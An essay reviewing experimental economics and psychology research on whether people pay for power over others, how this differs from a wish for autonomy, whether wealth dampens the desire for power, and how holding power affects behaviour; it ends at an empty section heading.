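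The closest evidence concerns a defensive form of the motive. Some psychologists distinguish hope of power, the wish to influence others because it is enjoyable, from fear of weakness, the wish to influence others to avoid being at their mercy. Schüler and colleagues cite a finding by Veroff and others that fear of weakness is higher among people of lower socioeconomic status, such as those with less education. Wealth might therefore reduce the wish for power among people who want it for protection, but not among those who enjoy influencing others. This is speculative, because the finding is a correlation and education is not the same as wealth. Schultheiss used the distinction in 2008, but by 2021 he and Köllner doubted that the evidence was strong enough to support it.

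## Will people pay for power over others that brings them no gain?

Story scores and questionnaires indicate who likes influencing other people, but not what they would give up to do it. Economists measure that by willingness to pay, the most money a person will give up for something. Willingness to pay for power itself is hard to measure because power usually brings other benefits. A department head who turns down a better-paid job with no staff may enjoy giving orders, or she may want the status and the freedom to set her own hours.

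In *Incumbency, Generosity and the Valuation of Power*, Foster, Nagler and Thornton (2021) let 128 participants at an Australian university trade the position of power in the dictator game, in which one player decides how much money to give another, who has to accept it. Players with the dictator role asked more to give it up than the others would pay to get it, just as people ask more for a mug they own than they would pay for the same one. But a dictator can keep all the money, so a high price may show only that people like money. Players who had given more away in earlier rounds offered more for the role, which is hard to explain by greed. They may have wanted to decide what the other player got, or to avoid depending on a stranger's generosity.

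Other experiments have found that people will pay to control their own earnings. To isolate the desire for power over others, an experiment has to make the payer's earnings depend only on the price she pays. It also has to account for the possibility that she cares how much the other person gets. Three experiments meet both requirements.

### Setting a stranger's earnings

In the Power Game, which Pikulina and Tergiman describe in *Preferences for power* (2020), two strangers start with $12.30 each. Player A can pay a fixed fee for the right to set player B's earnings at anything from $0 to $16.30. If A declines, both keep $12.30. B makes no decisions and cannot reward or punish A. The fee ranged from zero to $2 over nine rounds, and in a tenth round A received 25 cents for taking the power.

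All 288 participants, undergraduates at Pennsylvania State University, chose as if they were player A, without knowing which player they really were. About 64% paid a fee at least once. About 8% paid every time, even when the fee was $2, or 16% of what they would otherwise have earned.

Some participants may have paid because they wanted B to have more money, so the game has a second part. Suppose a woman paid $1 and gave B $16.30. She later has to choose between two fixed outcomes: $11.30 for her and $16.30 for B, or $12.30 each. If she paid out of generosity, she should pick the first, since it gives the same amounts she chose before. If she now prefers $12.30 each, she must have paid for the chance to set B's earnings herself, which a fixed outcome doesn't offer. Participants reversed 55% of the choices they had paid to make.

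Pikulina and Tergiman then classified the 178 people who paid up to a certain fee, which could be zero, and never above it. Of these, 27.5% paid only for the power, up to $1.08 on average, and another 4.5% paid partly for the power and partly for the outcome. Almost half paid nothing in either part.

The people who paid only for the power gave B $9.91 on average, so B would have been better off if they had kept their money. They also varied the amount a lot from round to round, as if they had no particular outcome in mind. Those who cared about the outcome nearly always gave B the full $16.30.

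People might also pay because they are bored or because they like having options. To account for boredom, the researchers made everyone type something after each decision, whether they had paid or not. They used follow-up games to test whether people were paying for options. When A set the amount that went to a charity instead of a person, only 4% of the people classified paid just for the power. When A's fee made a computer pick B's earnings at random, only 2% did. With about 50 people per game, these percentages represent two people and one person, but the drop from 27.5% is too large to be a fluke. Most of those who paid in the original game seem to have wanted to decide personally what happened to another person.

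### Buying power and leaving it unused

In *The Allures of Power*, Gidseg (2025) let 193 undergraduates at the University of Arizona choose how much power to buy. Each player started with $12.30, and the active player in each pair could spend up to $2 on the power to change her partner's earnings. If she spent *s*, she could lower them by up to *d* × *s* or raise them by up to *u* × *s*, where *d* and *u* changed from round to round.

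Suppose *d* and *u* are both 2 and she spends $1. She can set her partner's earnings anywhere from $10.30 to $14.30. If she chooses $13.30, she has spent 50 cents more than she needed to, because 50 cents would have bought a range that included that amount. The extra 50 cents bought only options she didn't use, even though she knew the terms when she paid and nothing has changed since.

On average, players left 24% of their range unused. Some of this may be error, because in some rounds a player could only help her partner or only hurt him. A player who overlooked this might have paid to help and then found that she could only hurt. In rounds where players could do both, they left 13% unused. The unused share did not shrink in later rounds, though it should have if players had been confused at first and then learned.

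Gidseg also ran a version in which players controlled their partner's points, which were worth nothing and appeared on the partner's screen at the end. Players spent an average of 59 cents a round to control the points, against 60 cents to control real money. But players who used their power to hurt their partners bought much less of it in the points version if they had already played for money. Boredom is also harder to rule out here than in the Power Game. Spending nothing ended the round, and nobody could leave until everyone had finished, so some players may have paid for something to do.

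Gidseg sorted the players into four types by what they did with their partners' real earnings:

| Type | Share of players | What they did | Average spending per round | Average change in partner's earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capricious | 37% | Raised earnings in some rounds and lowered them in others | $0.93 | +$0.40 |
| Benevolent | 28% | Raised earnings but never lowered them | $0.56 | +$0.89 |
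| Selfish | 24% | Bought power once or never | $0.03 | +$0.08 |
| Malevolent | 10% | Lowered earnings but never raised them | $0.85 | −$1.11 |

The capricious players show the clearest sign of a taste for power itself. They paid to raise their partner's earnings in one round and to lower them in the next. Every round started from the same $12.30, so a fixed preference about the partner's earnings can't explain the switch. These players also spent significantly more than the benevolent ones, so benevolent players would often fail to win a position of power if it went to whoever gave up the most for it.

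Players don't seem to have bought power for recognition. Gidseg told some players that their partner would see exactly what they had done, and told others that the partner would learn only that somebody had influenced his earnings. The two groups bought similar amounts of power and used it in similar ways.

The experiment is less good at identifying which individuals have a taste for power. Gidseg checked whether a player bought power over worthless points and whether, as in the Power Game, she reversed her choice when offered the same outcome without the power. The correlation between these two signs was only 0.25 across players and about zero within a given round. They test slightly different things, since a player can care about power and still care about her partner's earnings, but researchers would pick out different people depending on which sign they used.

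### Choosing between options of equal value

Gomez-Martinez and Herz first found two outcomes that a participant ranked equally, then asked what she would pay to choose between them.

In the first step, a participant makes ten choices about the earnings of two strangers. One option always gives them 2,000 points each. The other gives the first stranger 3,000 points and the second an amount that changes each time. Suppose a woman takes the equal split whenever the second stranger would otherwise get 1,590 points or less, and the unequal split whenever he would get 1,610 or more. She must value 3,000 and 1,600 about as much as 2,000 each. Gomez-Martinez and Herz model her satisfaction as the total number of points minus the gap between the strangers, multiplied by a number *γ* that represents how much she dislikes inequality:

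2,000 + 2,000 − *γ* × 0 = 3,000 + 1,600 − *γ* × 1,400

This gives a *γ* of about 0.43. Someone who cared only about the total would have a *γ* of zero and would accept the unequal split whenever the second stranger got more than 1,000.

In the second step, she gets 2,000 points, worth about £1.67, and faces the same two options with two new strangers. She can choose herself or leave the choice to another participant. Choosing herself may cost her up to 500 points or earn her a bonus of up to 500, depending on the round. Her earnings don't otherwise depend on who chooses or what they choose, and the decision is private. Since she likes both options equally, she has no reason to care which one the other participant would pick. If she pays 160 points to choose but refuses to pay 170, making the choice herself is worth about 165 points to her, or 14 pence.

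The researchers recruited 1,800 people online, 300 each from the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Portugal, Poland and Mexico. They excluded 286 for whom they couldn't find two equally good options. Of the remaining 1,514, 41.4% paid to choose, 39.8% would pay nothing either way, and 18.8% paid to avoid choosing. Those who paid to choose gave up 8.2% of their 2,000 points on average, and those who paid to avoid it gave up 4.7%. Men and women did not differ. The average net payment to choose was positive in every country, and was more than three times as high in Mexico as in the United States.

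The method depends on getting the first step right. If the woman in fact slightly prefers the equal split, she may pay just to make sure the strangers get it, which will look like a taste for power. To check, Gomez-Martinez and Herz looked separately at the 1,005 people whose first ten choices were perfectly consistent. They would pay 44 points on average, compared with 50 in the full sample, so mistakes in the first step explain little of the result.

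### The attitudes of people who pay for power

People who paid to choose were more favourable than others towards army rule and strong leaders who can ignore parliament and elections, and less favourable towards democracy. They were no more favourable towards government by experts. Willingness to pay was also higher among people who scored higher on social dominance orientation, a questionnaire measure of preference for hierarchy and for some groups dominating others. It was lower among people who put more weight on equality between the two strangers.

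These links are modest, but most of them held when Gomez-Martinez and Herz controlled for age, income, education and personality. They suggest that people who value power for itself are somewhat more willing than others to accept rule without checks. They don't show that a taste for power makes people authoritarian, since something else, such as upbringing, could cause both. The willingness to accept unchecked rule would be a problem if such people were also more likely to seek office, which the experiment didn't test.

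A questionnaire on the power motive, based on McClelland's work, poorly predicted who would pay. People who paid scored higher in a simple comparison, but the link was no longer significant after controlling for personality and background. Questionnaires usually predict deliberate choices like this one better than picture stories do. Gomez-Martinez and Herz suggest that the questionnaire measures both a liking for power and a liking for the status it brings. They did not collect picture stories, so it is unclear whether McClelland's implicit motive, which such stories measure, would have predicted the choice better.

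### Whether richer people pay less

Gomez-Martinez and Herz also recorded income, so their data are the most direct evidence here on whether richer people want power less. For each extra £10,000 of income, people would pay about 2 points (a sixth of a penny) less to choose, but the statistical evidence for any difference is weak at best. Among people whose choices were perfectly consistent, the drop was about 1 point or less and could easily be chance.

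The estimate implies that income makes almost no difference to what people would pay for power. If someone with £20,000 would pay 50 points to choose, someone with £40,000 would pay about 46. But under logarithmic utility, the price a person puts on power should rise in proportion to her wealth if her taste for it stays the same, so the richer person should pay 100. Taken literally, the estimate means that she cares less than half as much about power, which would support the view that wealth weakens the desire for it.

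People probably compared the price of a few pence with the 2,000 points they had just received, however, rather than with their whole income, as the literal reading assumes. Everyone received the same number of points. If so, the result means only that better-off people were about as willing as others to give up a small part of a small sum. This is some evidence that the taste for power doesn't disappear once people are comfortable. It doesn't show how people would choose between power and a fortune, and it compares people with different incomes rather than following anyone who became rich.

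Gidseg used students' monthly spending as a rough measure of how well off they were. For each additional $1,000 of monthly spending, students paid about 10 cents less per round for power over real money and 2 cents less for power over points. Neither figure was statistically significant after correction for the many characteristics Gidseg tested. Only about 2% of the students spent more than $3,000 a month, so this sample is even less informative about the rich.

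### How many people dislike power

Almost a fifth of the people in the six-country experiment paid to avoid choosing, but Gidseg found hardly anyone who disliked power. In the Power Game, too, 272 of the 288 participants accepted 25 cents to set B's earnings.

Part of the disagreement comes from how Gidseg measured dislike of power. A player counted as disliking power in a round only if she declined to buy it and later, when offered a fixed outcome, gave up money to raise her partner's earnings. This test identifies people who want to help but don't want to be in charge. Someone who hates being in charge and doesn't care what her partner earns would never buy power, and Gidseg would classify her as selfish. Gidseg acknowledges that the test underestimates dislike, so some of the 24% in the selfish group may belong with the people who paid to avoid choosing.

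The decisions also differed. A player in the Power Game or Gidseg's experiment could always leave the other person with $12.30, so she didn't have to harm anyone. In the six-country experiment, most participants had to decide which of two strangers would do worse. The woman in the example has to make either the first stranger lose 1,000 points or the second lose 400. She can also hand the decision to somebody else, which the other two experiments did not allow. People may enjoy power when they can use it harmlessly but want to avoid it when someone has to lose.

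The 18.8% figure is therefore probably the better guide to positions that involve hard choices between people, as most high offices do. It also means that many people would not need to be paid to give up power, since they would pay a little to be rid of the decision.

### Small stakes and the question of a limit

The average payer gave up 14 pence in the six-country experiment and about a dollar in the Power Game. People may pay such small amounts out of curiosity, and the payments are weak evidence about whether someone would turn down a fortune to keep control of a company. A person who gives up 8% of £1.67 might give up 8% of everything she owns for a large amount of power, or she might still give up only 14 pence.

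Gomez-Martinez and Herz think their figures are more likely to be too low than too high. Their participants got to make one private choice for strangers they would never meet, between two outcomes that the participants liked equally. It is plausible that someone who pays even for that would pay more to run a ministry, but a ministry also brings a salary, a staff and a chance to change policy, so the amount she would pay for it would no longer measure only her taste for power. The choice of participants also limits the findings. Two of the experiments used American undergraduates, and the third used people aged 55 or under who take online surveys for money. If people with a strong taste for power seek out powerful positions, we can learn little about those who hold them from the average participant.

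None of the experiments measured whether the taste for power has a limit. Pikulina and Tergiman came closest, with a version of the Power Game in which A could give B no more than $12.30. The people who paid only for power would pay 60 cents on average in this version, compared with $1.08 when the range went up to $16.30. They valued the wider range more, at least up to that point, but this may have been more because it let them be generous than because it was larger. The 60 cents is also an average of only ten people. Gidseg's players bought more power when it was cheaper, but people do the same with most goods, including ones they eventually have enough of. A better test would keep offering participants a wider range, or more people to control, for free and see whether they ever declined.

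The little evidence available does not show that using power satisfies the wish for it, even for a while, although Atkinson and Birch's theory predicts that it should. Pikulina and Tergiman had everyone play the first part of the Power Game again at the end of the session. Among the 40 people who paid only for power both times, the average amount they would pay fell only from $1.24 to $1.17. This group leaves out anyone who lost interest completely, but about four-fifths of those who paid only for power the first time did so again. Gidseg's players also spent about as much in later rounds as in earlier ones. The wish for power may still weaken with use, but over a longer period than an hour of setting strangers' earnings.

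## Do people want to rule others or to be free of their rule?

People who pay to set a stranger's earnings evidently want power over others, but most people who seek promotion or office may want such power only as a way to get personal control. A woman who applies to run her department, for example, may be tired of a manager who rewrites her reports, and taking his job may be the only way to get rid of him.

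If that is right, contests over power should be easier to end than Russell thought. A person has enough personal control once nobody interferes with the things she cares about, and she can usually have it without taking any from other people. Freelancers, for example, can't all be one another's boss, but they can all choose their own hours.

### Autonomy and influence at work

A manager's job offers both influence over the staff and freedom from at least one boss, so wanting the job doesn't show which of the two a person is after. In 2016 the psychologist Joris Lammers and colleagues published nine studies on this question, with participants from Europe, the United States and India.

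One experiment asked people to imagine a promotion that brought prestige and power but no extra money, according to a New York Magazine article quoted on the press page of C-SEB, a Cologne research centre (*Pressemitteilungen & Medienberichterstattung*, 2016). The research covered more than 2,000 people, who were nearly two and a half times as likely to take a job with more autonomy as one with more influence (Cooper, 2016, *Autonomy could be the key to workplace happiness*).

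Other experiments changed how much autonomy or influence people felt they had. In *Does Influence Beget Autonomy?*, Leach, Weick and Lammers describe two, with 205 Americans and 181 Indians. Participants were randomly assigned to recall an occasion when they had controlled others, lacked such control, been free of others' control, or been under it. Across the nine studies, gaining autonomy reduced people's desire for power, but gaining influence did not.

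Lammers and colleagues concluded that people want power mainly for the autonomy. But Russell would also have expected influence to leave the desire for power as strong as before, because he thought that people never get enough of it. The job choices count against him, since people who craved influence should have taken the job that offered it. Still, the ratio was two and a half to one, so if 50 people in 100 took the job with more autonomy, about 20 would have taken the one with more influence, which is a sizeable minority.

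These were also short experiments about imagined jobs and remembered occasions. Remembering a time of freedom may briefly reduce the desire for power without changing long-term ambitions. The recall method warrants some caution too. Lammers had used it in a 2009 experiment on how influence and autonomy affect stereotyping and the readiness to pursue rewards. *Replication of Study 1 in "Differentiating Social and Personal Power"* repeated that experiment with 295 people instead of 113. It found no effect on the pursuit of rewards and a much weaker effect on stereotyping. Neither version measured the desire for power, so the replication doesn't refute the 2016 findings.

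### Power and choice as substitutes

Six earlier experiments, reported in *Power and Choice* (Dubois, Inesi and colleagues, 2011), bear more directly on wealth. The paper proposes that power over others and choice in one's own affairs both serve a need for control, so having one should reduce the desire for the other.

In one experiment, participants imagined themselves as a boss or an employee and then chose between shops. Those who imagined being powerless favoured a shop that stocked fifteen versions of a product over one with a smaller range, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *We've Got to Have It Under Control*. Conversely, Medical Xpress' *It's all about control* (2011) reports that people with plenty of choice strove less for power. Once people had either power or choice, gaining the other brought diminishing returns.

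Money buys choice, so this is some evidence that wealth can substitute for power, as Keynes hoped. But choosing from many products in a shop is very different from having a career in politics, and the participants only imagined being powerless.

The experiments also seem to contradict Lammers, because power satisfied the need for control in the experiments, but influence did not satisfy the desire for power in Lammers's studies. The most likely explanation is that a boss has both influence over the staff and some freedom from orders, while an employee may have neither. Comparing bosses with employees therefore can't show whether influence or freedom satisfied people. If it was freedom, the two sets of results agree.

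### Whether influence brings independence

People who seek a senior post for independence assume that seniority brings it. Leach and colleagues tested this assumption with 298 students and pooled the results with data on 498 people from Lammers's earlier experiments. The students spent seven minutes writing about an occasion when they had or lacked influence or autonomy, then rated how much control they'd had over others and over what happened to themselves. Another group wrote about their last trip to buy groceries.

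The table shows how much autonomy people reported when they had controlled others, compared with other occasions. The differences are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's ratings vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| Controlling others, compared with | Difference in autonomy |
|---|---|
| Being under others' control | +1.41 |
| Having no control over others | +0.15 (could be chance) |
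| A neutral occasion, such as buying groceries | −0.09 (could be chance) |
| Being free of others' control | −0.70 |

Being in charge felt much freer than being under someone else's control, but no freer than an ordinary trip to the shops. Influence may therefore help people who lack independence gain a normal amount of it, but add little beyond that. A survey of another 266 students was consistent with this. The correlation between people's sense of influence and their sense of control over their own lives was only 0.21, and the link was strongest among those who had little of either.

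Leach and colleagues suggest that modern managers have to look after their subordinates' interests and are appraised by people above and below them. Having worked longer doesn't guarantee independence either. *The growth and collapse of autonomy at work* (2025) followed more than 400,000 workers in three rich countries and found that people in the second half of their careers have less autonomy than one would expect, though it compared workers by age rather than rank.

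The result for influence is uncertain. Most of the new participants were young women at university, who may have been recalling a group project rather than a management job. Results varied between samples, and the margin of error around the 0.15 estimate runs from a moderate loss of autonomy (−0.47) to a fairly large gain (0.77).

If the finding is right, people may seek power to gain independence and be disappointed. A junior manager who still feels constrained after a promotion may decide that she needs another one. To an onlooker she would seem to want endless power, like Russell's would-be omnipotent, when she only wants to be left alone. Leach and colleagues add that Lammers's last study gave some sign that people do gain autonomy at the very top of an organisation, where nobody gives them orders. Even a modest wish for independence could therefore lead some people to seek the final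 say.

### The price of keeping a decision

Economists have measured what people will give up to keep the right to make a decision. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2013) describes a game in which a principal starts with the right to decide and may give it to an agent. Whoever has the right picks one of two projects and chooses its probability of success. A higher probability costs more. The principal usually earns more from one project and the agent from the other.

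The principal names the lowest probability of success at which she would let the agent decide. If the agent has chosen a probability at least that high, he gets the right to decide; otherwise, she keeps it. It is in her interest to name the probability at which she is indifferent between keeping the right and handing it over.

Suppose that success pays the principal 220 points with her own favourite project and 190 with the agent's, and failure pays her 100. Choosing a success rate of *p* per cent costs the person who decides 0.01 × *p*² points. If she keeps the right and chooses 60%, she pays 36 points, so she has a 60% chance of 184 and a 40% chance of 64:

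0.60 × 184 + 0.40 × 64 = 136

If the agent decides, he pays the cost and picks his own favourite project. A 40% chance of success would then also give her 136 points on average (0.40 × 190 + 0.60 × 100). A woman who cared only about her average earnings would let him decide at 40%. But suppose she insists on 65%:

0.65 × 190 + 0.35 × 100 = 158.5

She treats an average of 158.5 points if she gives up the decision as no better than 136 points if she keeps it. Making the decision herself seems to be worth 22.5 points to her, or about 16.5% of the 136 points.

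A principal may insist on 65% for reasons other than wanting control, such as her attitude to risk or concern for the agent's earnings. So Bartling and colleagues later showed each principal the two gambles that her own choices had produced, without saying where they came from, and asked for the smallest certain payment she would accept instead of each. In the game she had treated the gambles as equally good. If she now asks for more to give up the gamble that came from letting the agent decide, the difference is how much she was willing to sacrifice to stay in charge.

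On average, principals valued gambles 16.7% more when the agent decided than when they decided themselves. Most principals put a positive value on deciding, and the result held in all ten versions of the game. They valued deciding more when the agent's interests were closer to their own, even though they then had less to fear from letting the agent decide.

The amount participants gave up also rose in step with the stakes. This partly answers the worry that people in these experiments give up only pennies out of curiosity, since curiosity alone would give them no reason to pay more when more was at stake. However, the sums were still small enough for a laboratory experiment.

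Bartling and colleagues cite other research finding that entrepreneurs give up earnings to work for themselves, and that scientists do something similar. Many self-employed people have no staff, so they are presumably giving up income for independence. Other cases are harder to interpret. The drug companies Glaxo Wellcome and SmithKline Beecham abandoned a merger in 1998 because their top executives couldn't agree on who would decide what, and merged two years later, after SmithKline Beecham's chief executive had retired. The executives may have wanted to run the combined company, or to avoid working under one another. The 16.7% premium is ambiguous in the same way, because a principal who keeps the decision gains power over the agent and also escapes the agent's power over her.

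### Separating independence from power

In *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020) repeated the game in France and Japan and sometimes replaced the agent with a computer program. They considered three motives. Self-reliance is the wish to carry out one's own decision, independence is the wish not to be affected by another person's decision, and power is the wish to decide for another person.

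| Who decides if the principal doesn't | Who else the decision affects | Possible motives for keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| A person | That person | Self-reliance, independence, power |
| A program | Nobody | Self-reliance |
| A program | A person with no say | Self-reliance, power |

Suppose a program will decide if a principal gives up control. If she pays more to keep control when the decision affects a passive person than when it affects nobody else, the difference must come from a desire for power, because nothing else has changed. If she pays still more when a person would decide instead of the program, the extra must come from a desire for independence.

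Principals in both countries valued control, but self-reliance was the only statistically significant motive. They paid to carry out their own decision even when they had no human rival and no one to rule.

*Decision Rights* (Neri and Rommeswinkel, 2018) used a different game and found a different main motive. One player bid for the right to choose between two options that affected both players' earnings. The researchers varied how much this right let the bidder control her own earnings, control the other player's earnings, or prevent the other player's choice from affecting hers. A second game measured the bidder's attitude to risk, since a cautious person might bid high to avoid an uncertain payment.

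On average, bidders valued the right itself at about 20% of the gap between the best and worst outcomes. A dislike of interference best explained the behaviour of 56 to 77% of participants, depending on the analysis. Evidence that people enjoyed making a choice or having power over the other player was weak.

The experiments therefore gave different results for independence, which was the main motive in one and not a significant motive in the other. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that the order of events may explain the difference. In their game, the principal had already chosen a project and a probability of success, and may have cared so much about carrying out her plan that she hardly minded who would replace it. Neri and Rommeswinkel asked for bids before the player had chosen anything. In both experiments, the motive was a form of personal control, and participants showed little desire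 for power over others.

### Why other experiments find a taste for power

The games about decision rights offered people something different from the experiments of Gomez-Martinez and Herz and of Gidseg, who found that many people pay for power over strangers that earns them nothing. This may explain why the results seem to conflict. In the games about decision rights, the player's own earnings were at stake, and power over the other person was a by-product. Neri and Rommeswinkel's bidder knew which option was better for her, but each option was equally likely to be good or bad for the other player, so she could affect his earnings without knowing whether she was helping him. In the experiments where people paid for power, they could decide what the other person got. That may matter a good deal, because hardly anyone in the Power Game paid just for power when a computer picked the amount.

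Averages can also hide a minority who value power. Suppose one principal in ten would give up 20 points for power over the agent and the other nine would give up nothing. The average value of power would be 2 points, which an experiment comparing separate groups could easily miss. People who dislike power would lower the average further, and in the six-country experiment almost a fifth of participants paid to avoid choosing for others. Ferreira and colleagues warn against concluding from their result that power is not a motive. Likewise, if a dislike of interference best explains the behaviour of 56 to 77% of people, something else better explains the behaviour of the remaining 23 to 44%, though it need not be power.

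The same person can want both to rule others and to be free of their rule. In *A Cross-Country Study of Preferences for Choice Autonomy*, Freundt and Herz measured how much people would pay to choose for themselves between options they liked equally, a method close to the one Gomez-Martinez and Herz used for choices about strangers. People in all nine countries they studied commonly preferred to choose for themselves, and the preference was stronger among those who valued self-reliance.

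These studies suggest that many people want to run their own lives and that a smaller but substantial group also enjoys deciding for others. Estimates of that group's size depend heavily on the method. In Lammers's job experiment, the people drawn to influence may have wanted the status, and many of those who paid for power in the other experiments might not pay much more than a few pence.

### What wealth can satisfy

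Wealth should be a good deal of help to people who want personal control. Someone with savings can leave a bad boss without needing to become a boss herself. If the results of the experiments on power and choice hold outside the laboratory, having that choice should also make her less interested in power. Universal wealth could give everyone this freedom, and people who sought senior posts only to avoid taking orders would stop competing for them.

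Wealth would do much less for people who want to rule than for people who want to be free of others' rule. Bartling and colleagues quote an extreme example from Adam Smith, who argued in his Glasgow lectures of 1762 and 1763 that a democracy of slave owners would never abolish slavery. Smith thought that such owners loved domination and preferred giving orders to bargaining with people they considered inferior. An owner who felt that way could become rich enough to hire all the labour he needed and still prefer slaves, because hired workers can refuse. Slavery was also profitable, so the owners' resistance to abolition is not clear evidence of a taste for power, but greater wealth would have weakened only the financial motive.

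People who want only independence can still end up competing for control when they depend on the same thing. A farmer downstream of a dam may only want to be sure that nobody will cut off her water. Wealth solves her problem if it can buy her a deep well, but if the dam is the valley's only source of water, she needs a say in how it is run, however rich she is. Advanced AI could resemble the dam if everyone comes to rely on a few systems, since a larger income would not free users from the people who set the rules.

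## How does holding power change people, and does it make them want more?

A woman who takes over her department to escape a meddling manager may want something different after running it for a year. She may have got used to having the last word, or begun to see her staff mainly as people who can finish her projects. If power changes people like this, their reasons for seeking a position are a poor guide to what would persuade them to leave it.

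Psychologists have studied the effects of power in the laboratory since the early 1970s, when David Kipnis gave some participants control over what happened to others. Most of the hundreds of experiments since then examine how power affects the way people think and treat others, and very few test whether it makes people want more power.

### Approach, inhibition and goals

*Power, Approach and Inhibition* (Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson, 2000) set out the theory that has dominated the field since its journal publication in 2003. The theory draws on the idea that two brain systems regulate behaviour. The approach system responds to rewards and makes a person pursue them, while the inhibition system responds to threats and makes a person stop and look around.

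Powerful people live among rewards and opportunities, so power should activate the approach system and make them feel more cheerful, think quickly and act with little restraint. People with little power face more threats and constraints, so they should feel worse, deliberate more and pay close attention to what others want. For example, a manager might announce a half-formed idea in a meeting, while a trainee checks the manager's face before speaking.

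Guinote (2017), in *How Power Affects People*, also uses the approach system to explain power's effects but gives pleasure a smaller role. In this account, power makes people more ready to think, speak and act, and strengthens their pursuit of whatever goal matters most to them at the time. That goal may be food or sex, but it more often comes from their job or character.

Which theory is right affects whether wealth could satisfy people in power. If power mainly made people keener on rewards, a minister might give up her post for a large enough reward. If Guinote is right, a minister who cares about railways will pursue them more intensely once she is in office, and a personal fortune would not satisfy that aim. Neither theory implies that she will want more power for its own sake, but she may soon want control of the budget because she can't build a railway without it.

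The theory of approach and inhibition also has a gap. *Low power individuals in social power research* (Schaerer, du Plessis and colleagues, 2018) points out that specialists treat the approach and inhibition systems as separate structures in the nervous system. So even if power activates the approach system, a lack of power need not activate the inhibition system.

### Remembered power, assigned roles and real authority

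The quickest way to make people feel powerful or powerless is to have them recall a time they felt that way, as Lammers did. Nautilus' *Why Power Brings Out Your True Self* (2017) describes an experiment in which people who felt powerful were more likely to move or unplug an annoying fan that was blowing on them. In another, students drew an alien creature, some after seeing an example with wings. Seeing the example made students who had recalled being powerless more likely to add wings, but made no difference to those who had recalled having power.

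But remembering power isn't the same as having it. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues warn in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* that participants may guess what the researchers expect, and that their actions usually have few consequences. Remembering a time when someone else was in charge may also be less pleasant than remembering being in charge, and low spirits, rather than a lack of power, could explain why people put up with the fan.

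At least one important result from this method has failed to replicate. A central prediction of approach theory is that power makes people readier to pursue rewards, but remembering having power did not have this effect in the larger repeat of Lammers's 2009 experiment. This is a reason to give more weight to experiments that use other methods, though one failure doesn't refute the theory.

Some researchers assign roles instead. In an experiment by Susan Fiske and Eric Dépret, participants assessed applicants for an internship. Some believed their view would count for 30% of the final decision, and others believed it would count for nothing. Assigning a role comes closer to giving someone real power, but roles bring expectations. A student who has just become a "manager" may give orders because she thinks managers should.

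The strongest experiments randomly assign some people real authority over other people's pay and let them profit from it. Random assignment matters because comparing actual bosses with their staff can be misleading. Sturm and Antonakis point out that corrupt people may seek power, so a dishonest boss may have been just as dishonest before her promotion.

### Having power or lacking it

Schaerer and colleagues reviewed 399 published studies of power. In 257 of them (64.4%), the researchers compared people high in power with people low in power and had no third group for comparison. If the powerful group speaks up more in such a study, power may have made them bold, or a lack of power may have made the others timid. Yet in more than half of these studies the researchers attributed the difference to high power, and in only 6% to low power.

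Only 68 studies (17%) compared both high-power and low-power groups with a neutral group. Another 71 compared only a high-power group with a neutral one, a design that *Psychological science's preoccupation with the powerful* (Schaerer, du Plessis and colleagues, 2016) had already criticised for overestimating the effect of high power. Three compared only a low-power group with a neutral one.

Schaerer and colleagues then repeated two earlier experiments with all three groups, in two online samples of 900 people each. Participants described someone at work who had less power than they did, the same amount or more. Half rated how likely they were to speak first in situations such as a brainstorming meeting with that person. The rest rated how much they saw the person as a means to an end, for instance whether they tended to contact that person when they needed something. The table shows the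 average rating in each sample, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Participant's position | Likely to speak first | Sees the other person as a means to an end |
|---|---|---|
| More power | 5.74 and 5.43 | 4.54 and 4.43 |
| Equal power | 5.25 and 5.13 | 3.93 and 3.81 |
| Less power | 4.24 and 4.50 | 4.43 and 4.55 |

People with more power were more willing to speak first, as earlier researchers had found. But about two-thirds of the gap between the most and least powerful arose because people with less power held back.

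The results in the last column fit poorly with the idea that power makes people use others. Participants saw subordinates as a means to an end more than they did equals, but they saw their bosses that way just as much. Schaerer and colleagues suggest that an unequal relationship makes both sides think about what they can get from it, such as labour for the employer and income for the employee. Another possible explanation is that participants who had to think of an equal at work thought of a friend. Either way, without a low-power group, researchers would have attributed this tendency to having power, when people with little power show it too.

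### Leaders who can take from their followers

In their first experiment, Bendahan and colleagues randomly chose 162 of 478 students at a Swiss business school to be leaders with authority over pay, and the other students became followers. In the simplest version, the leader started with 220 points and her one follower with 190. She could leave these amounts alone, give up 10 points so that the follower gained 20, or take 50 extra points and make the follower lose 60. Some leaders had a fourth option, which gave them 150 extra points and took 180 in total from their followers. Some had three followers, who shared any loss. The points were worth money, and leaders earned about $16 on average for a quarter of an hour.

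A leader with one follower and three options had an estimated 39% chance of taking extra points at her follower's expense. The estimate was 61% with three followers and three options, 59% with one follower and four options, and 78% with three followers and four options.

Bendahan and colleagues think that power reduces the discomfort of breaking a social norm. They model the leader's satisfaction roughly like this:

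*L* + *l* × *x* − *c* × max(*x* − *n*, 0)

Here *L* is what the leader starts with, *x* is how many steps she moves the split in her favour, and *l* is what each step earns her. The norm, *n*, is the most steps that other people find acceptable, and *c* is her discomfort at each step beyond it. If each step earns her 5 points and a step beyond the norm feels as bad as losing 6, she stops at the norm. If power reduces that discomfort to 4, she takes as much as she can.

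But the leaders with more power also faced different temptations. If a leader takes 50 points from one follower, that follower loses 60. If she takes the same 50 from three followers together, each loses only 20, which she may find easier to justify even if her conscience hasn't changed. And a leader who would need 100 points to overcome her scruples will refuse an extra 50 but accept an extra 150. Real officials often face similar temptations, since they can take a little from each of a million taxpayers. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what people with power will do than of a change in their character.

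The second experiment followed 168 leaders over fifteen rounds. Beforehand, participants said what a responsible leader should do. Only about 3% said a leader should take extra points, and the researchers told everyone this result. All the leaders had one follower for the first five rounds. Then 72 of them got two more followers, and for the last five rounds they also got the most lucrative option.

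Bendahan and colleagues looked at the leaders who had not approved of taking extra points. In the last ten rounds, 47% of those whose power stayed the same never took any, compared with 19% of those who gained power.

The timing suggests that temptation explains much of the difference. Leaders who gained power had an estimated 20% chance of taking extra points in all five rounds of a stage at first, 25% with the extra followers and 39% once the fourth option was available. The first rise was small enough that it could be due to chance, and the larger one came only when leaders could take more. For the other leaders, the figure stayed between 13% and 15%, so time alone made little difference.

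### Enforcers who exempt themselves

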